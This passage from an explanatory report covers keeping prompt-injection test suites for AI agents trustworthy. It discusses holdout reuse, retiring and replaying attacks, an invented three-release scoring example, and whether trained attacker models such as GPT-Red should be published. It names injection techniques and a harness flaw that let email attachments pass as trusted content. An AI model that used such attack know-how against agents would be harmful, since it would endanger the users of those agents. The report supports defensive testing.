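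Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in ordinary machine learning, where researchers call the test data a holdout set, in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Their overview, *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, demonstrates the problem on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst picked the 500 attributes that best predicted the label in the training data, dropped those that the holdout didn't confirm, and built a classifier from the rest. The classifier scored over 63% on the reused holdout, even though no classifier can be expected to beat 50% on new data of this kind.

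Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls all access to the holdout. In a suite, the analyst's question would be how often attacks succeed. Thresholdout works as follows:

1. It compares the average on the training data, $E_t$, with the average on the holdout, $E_h$.
2. If $|E_h-E_t|$ is below a slightly randomised threshold, it returns $E_t$. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
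3. If the gap is larger, it returns $E_h$ with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than the square of that size.

They also give a simpler argument based on how much the analyst has learned. If all the answers so far fit into $k$ bits, there are at most $2^k$ possible sets of answers. The chance of a badly misleading result is therefore at most $2^k$ times what it would be on fresh data.

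Suppose a sealed set has 200 independent scenarios. The chance that it understates a new model's true attack success rate by more than 15 percentage points is at most

$$e^{-2\times200\times0.15^2}\approx0.00012.$$

If developers have learned only whether each of nine earlier releases passed, the limit for the tenth is $2^9\times0.00012$, or about 6%. Publishing the outcome of every scenario could reveal 200 bits for one release, which would make the limit useless.

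These results support reporting little from the sealed set, but their guarantees don't extend to a typical suite. The proofs for Thresholdout assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, whereas testers choose scenarios deliberately, and the scenarios often share goals. The results also depend on each other when an attacker carries lessons from one scenario to the next, as PIMiner does.

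The size of the holdout is also a problem. Even if the tester fixes 50 questions in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,500 independent scenarios to answer them all to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. The holdout in the noise experiment had 10,000 examples.

The theory also doesn't cover a new kind of attacker, because that changes the distribution. It doesn't remove selection bias if one model's failures determined which scenarios went into the sealed set. Thresholdout controls only its own answers, so a tester who runs sealed attacks through a company's public interface still sends that company the text, whatever the tester later reports.

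### Adding, retraining, retiring and re-grading

The suite needs new items when the agent gets a new tool, when an incident or outside test reveals a new technique, or when a cell in the grid has too few scenarios. Each release also needs a newly adapted attacker. A test from *Climbing the Hill* runs the frozen attacker on the new model before any training. It takes little compute and helps show whether training can start directly on that model or needs an easier intermediate target.

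That training can start from the same set of old weights for every release, which keeps the comparison fair, or from the latest weights, which probably gives a stronger attacker. A team that can do both should use the first to track the trend and the second to look for weaknesses.

Maintainers can drop an attack from the main score once every current defender resists it, especially if developers have trained on it. OpenAI reported in its GPT-Red announcement that its latest model resisted over 97% of attacks on several of the company's indirect-injection benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further progress. Maintainers should remove a broken scenario, such as one with an impossible user task, from the score for all releases at once.

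Retired attacks are still useful as regression tests, which check whether an old fault has returned. A change to the harness or a new round of training can undo an earlier fix, and rerunning stored attacks is a quick way to detect this.

Whenever the judge changes, the tester needs to re-grade the stored transcripts from every release with the new judge. Otherwise, a change in grading can look like a change in the model.

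A fixed core prevents a similar confusion about scenarios. AgentDojo grew from 629 cases to 949 in the version that Damianakis and Psounis used, and all the extra cases are in the office workspace, where attacks succeed less often. Based on figures from Yin and colleagues, the added cases alone lower Terra's ASR@10 from about 36% to 30%.

### Three releases of an invented suite

Suppose a team tests an office assistant with a core of 200 scenarios. It adds 50 calendar scenarios before release 2 and 50 coding scenarios before release 3, without choosing them for their success against either release. It also replays 120 retired attacks that beat early prototypes. Every adapted attacker starts from the same weights, trains on the same separate set of scenarios and gets the same budget. The table shows how many scenarios the attackers broke.

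| | Release 1 | Release 2 | Release 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core, frozen attackers, first grading | 48 (24%) | 12 (6%) | 10 (5%) |
| Core, frozen attackers, re-graded | 40 (20%) | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |
| Core, adapted attacker | 110 (55%) | 96 (48%) | 60 (30%) |
| Calendar, frozen attackers | – | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| Coding, frozen attackers | – | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| Retired attacks that work again | 0 | 0 | 7 |
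| User tasks completed without an attack | 80% | 79% | 80% |

The developer trained release 2 on attacks by the frozen attackers. These attackers' success rate on the core fell from 20% to 5%, while the adapted attacker's fell only from 55% to 48%, a drop that could easily be due to chance with 200 scenarios. Most of the apparent progress was therefore against attackers whose attacks had been used in training.

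Release 3 shows the opposite problem. The frozen attackers still broke 5% of the core, but the adapted attacker's success rate fell from 48% to 30%. A team with only frozen attackers would have reported no improvement on the core. The agent completed as many user tasks as before, so it didn't resist more attacks by abandoning tasks.

Before release 3, the team found that its judge had counted drafted payments as completed ones. Re-grading removed eight successes from release 1 and two from release 2, which eliminated the apparent improvement from 12 to 10 between releases 2 and 3.

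Scoring each release on every scenario available at the time would have been misleading. Release 2 would have scored 30 out of 250 (12%) and release 3 would have scored 45 out of 300 (15%). Release 3 would have looked worse only because the team had added the difficult coding scenarios. When the team ran release 2 on those too, it scored 60 out of 300 (20%). This comparison requires access to the old model, so the team should run it before the provider withdraws that version.

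The seven retired attacks that worked again all arrived in email attachments. After an update, the harness had stopped marking attachments as outside content, and the team could fix that before launch.

After two releases at 5%, the frozen part of the core has little left to measure. The team can start a second core for release 4 and run release 3 on both cores to link the old scores to the new ones.

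### Whether to release trained attackers

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from its deployed models so that malicious users can't access the capabilities it trained into the attacker. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share. Academic groups have mostly released their code. Wang and colleagues published the code for PIMiner, Yin and colleagues did the same for *Climbing the Hill*, and Damianakis and Psounis are releasing AutoPI's generated attacks along with its code.

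The case for keeping a trained attacker secret is that anyone who can run it can carry out skilled attacks. GPT-Red broke a live vending-machine agent after practising on a simulation, and many companies with similar agents have had no chance to train them against it. Publishing an attacker can also make it less useful for testing, because developers can then train on its output.

Researchers who publish argue that weak tests are dangerous too. Yin and colleagues say evaluations with weak attackers can miss vulnerabilities and create a false sense of security. Outsiders also can't use OpenAI's attacker to check the robustness claims that rely on it, and smaller developers have nothing comparable to test with.

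Attack techniques may not stay secret for long. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another group independently discovered the fake chain-of-thought attack. Their paper also prints several of GPT-Red's attacks in full, although OpenAI is withholding GPT-Red itself.

Publishing code gives away less than publishing weights. Someone who downloads the code for *Climbing the Hill* and wants to train an attacker still has to pay for the queries and get access to suitable intermediate targets. PIMiner's written strategies are easier to reuse because they require no training.

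How much a release helps attackers also depends on what they already have. AutoPI's full sweep barely beat a public template on Claude Haiku 5.5, so publishing it seems to add little risk for that model. The case for withholding GPT-Red is much stronger.

Several options lie between full release and full secrecy:

- **Access through an evaluator.** A developer submits an agent to a trusted outside body, which runs the private attacker and returns success rates by goal and entry point.
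- **Access for approved researchers.** They can use the attacker on the owner's servers, with limits on targets and a log of every query.
- **Delayed release.** Affected developers get time to fix their products before the code or weights become public.

Giving an attacker like GPT-Red to an evaluator seems the best option. The evaluator could run GPT-Red against other companies' models and independent attackers against OpenAI's, which would address much of the circularity in OpenAI's own tests. The indirect injection contest's organisers already offer something similar by using their private attacks to test other developers' models.

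The evaluator would still have to decide how much to show each developer. A developer needs to see some successful attacks to fix the agent, but can also train on them. The evaluator could share examples from a development set and report only a brief verdict from the sealed set. Both sides would have to trust the evaluator with valuable secrets, and ideally someone other than the companies under test should pay for the evaluator's work.
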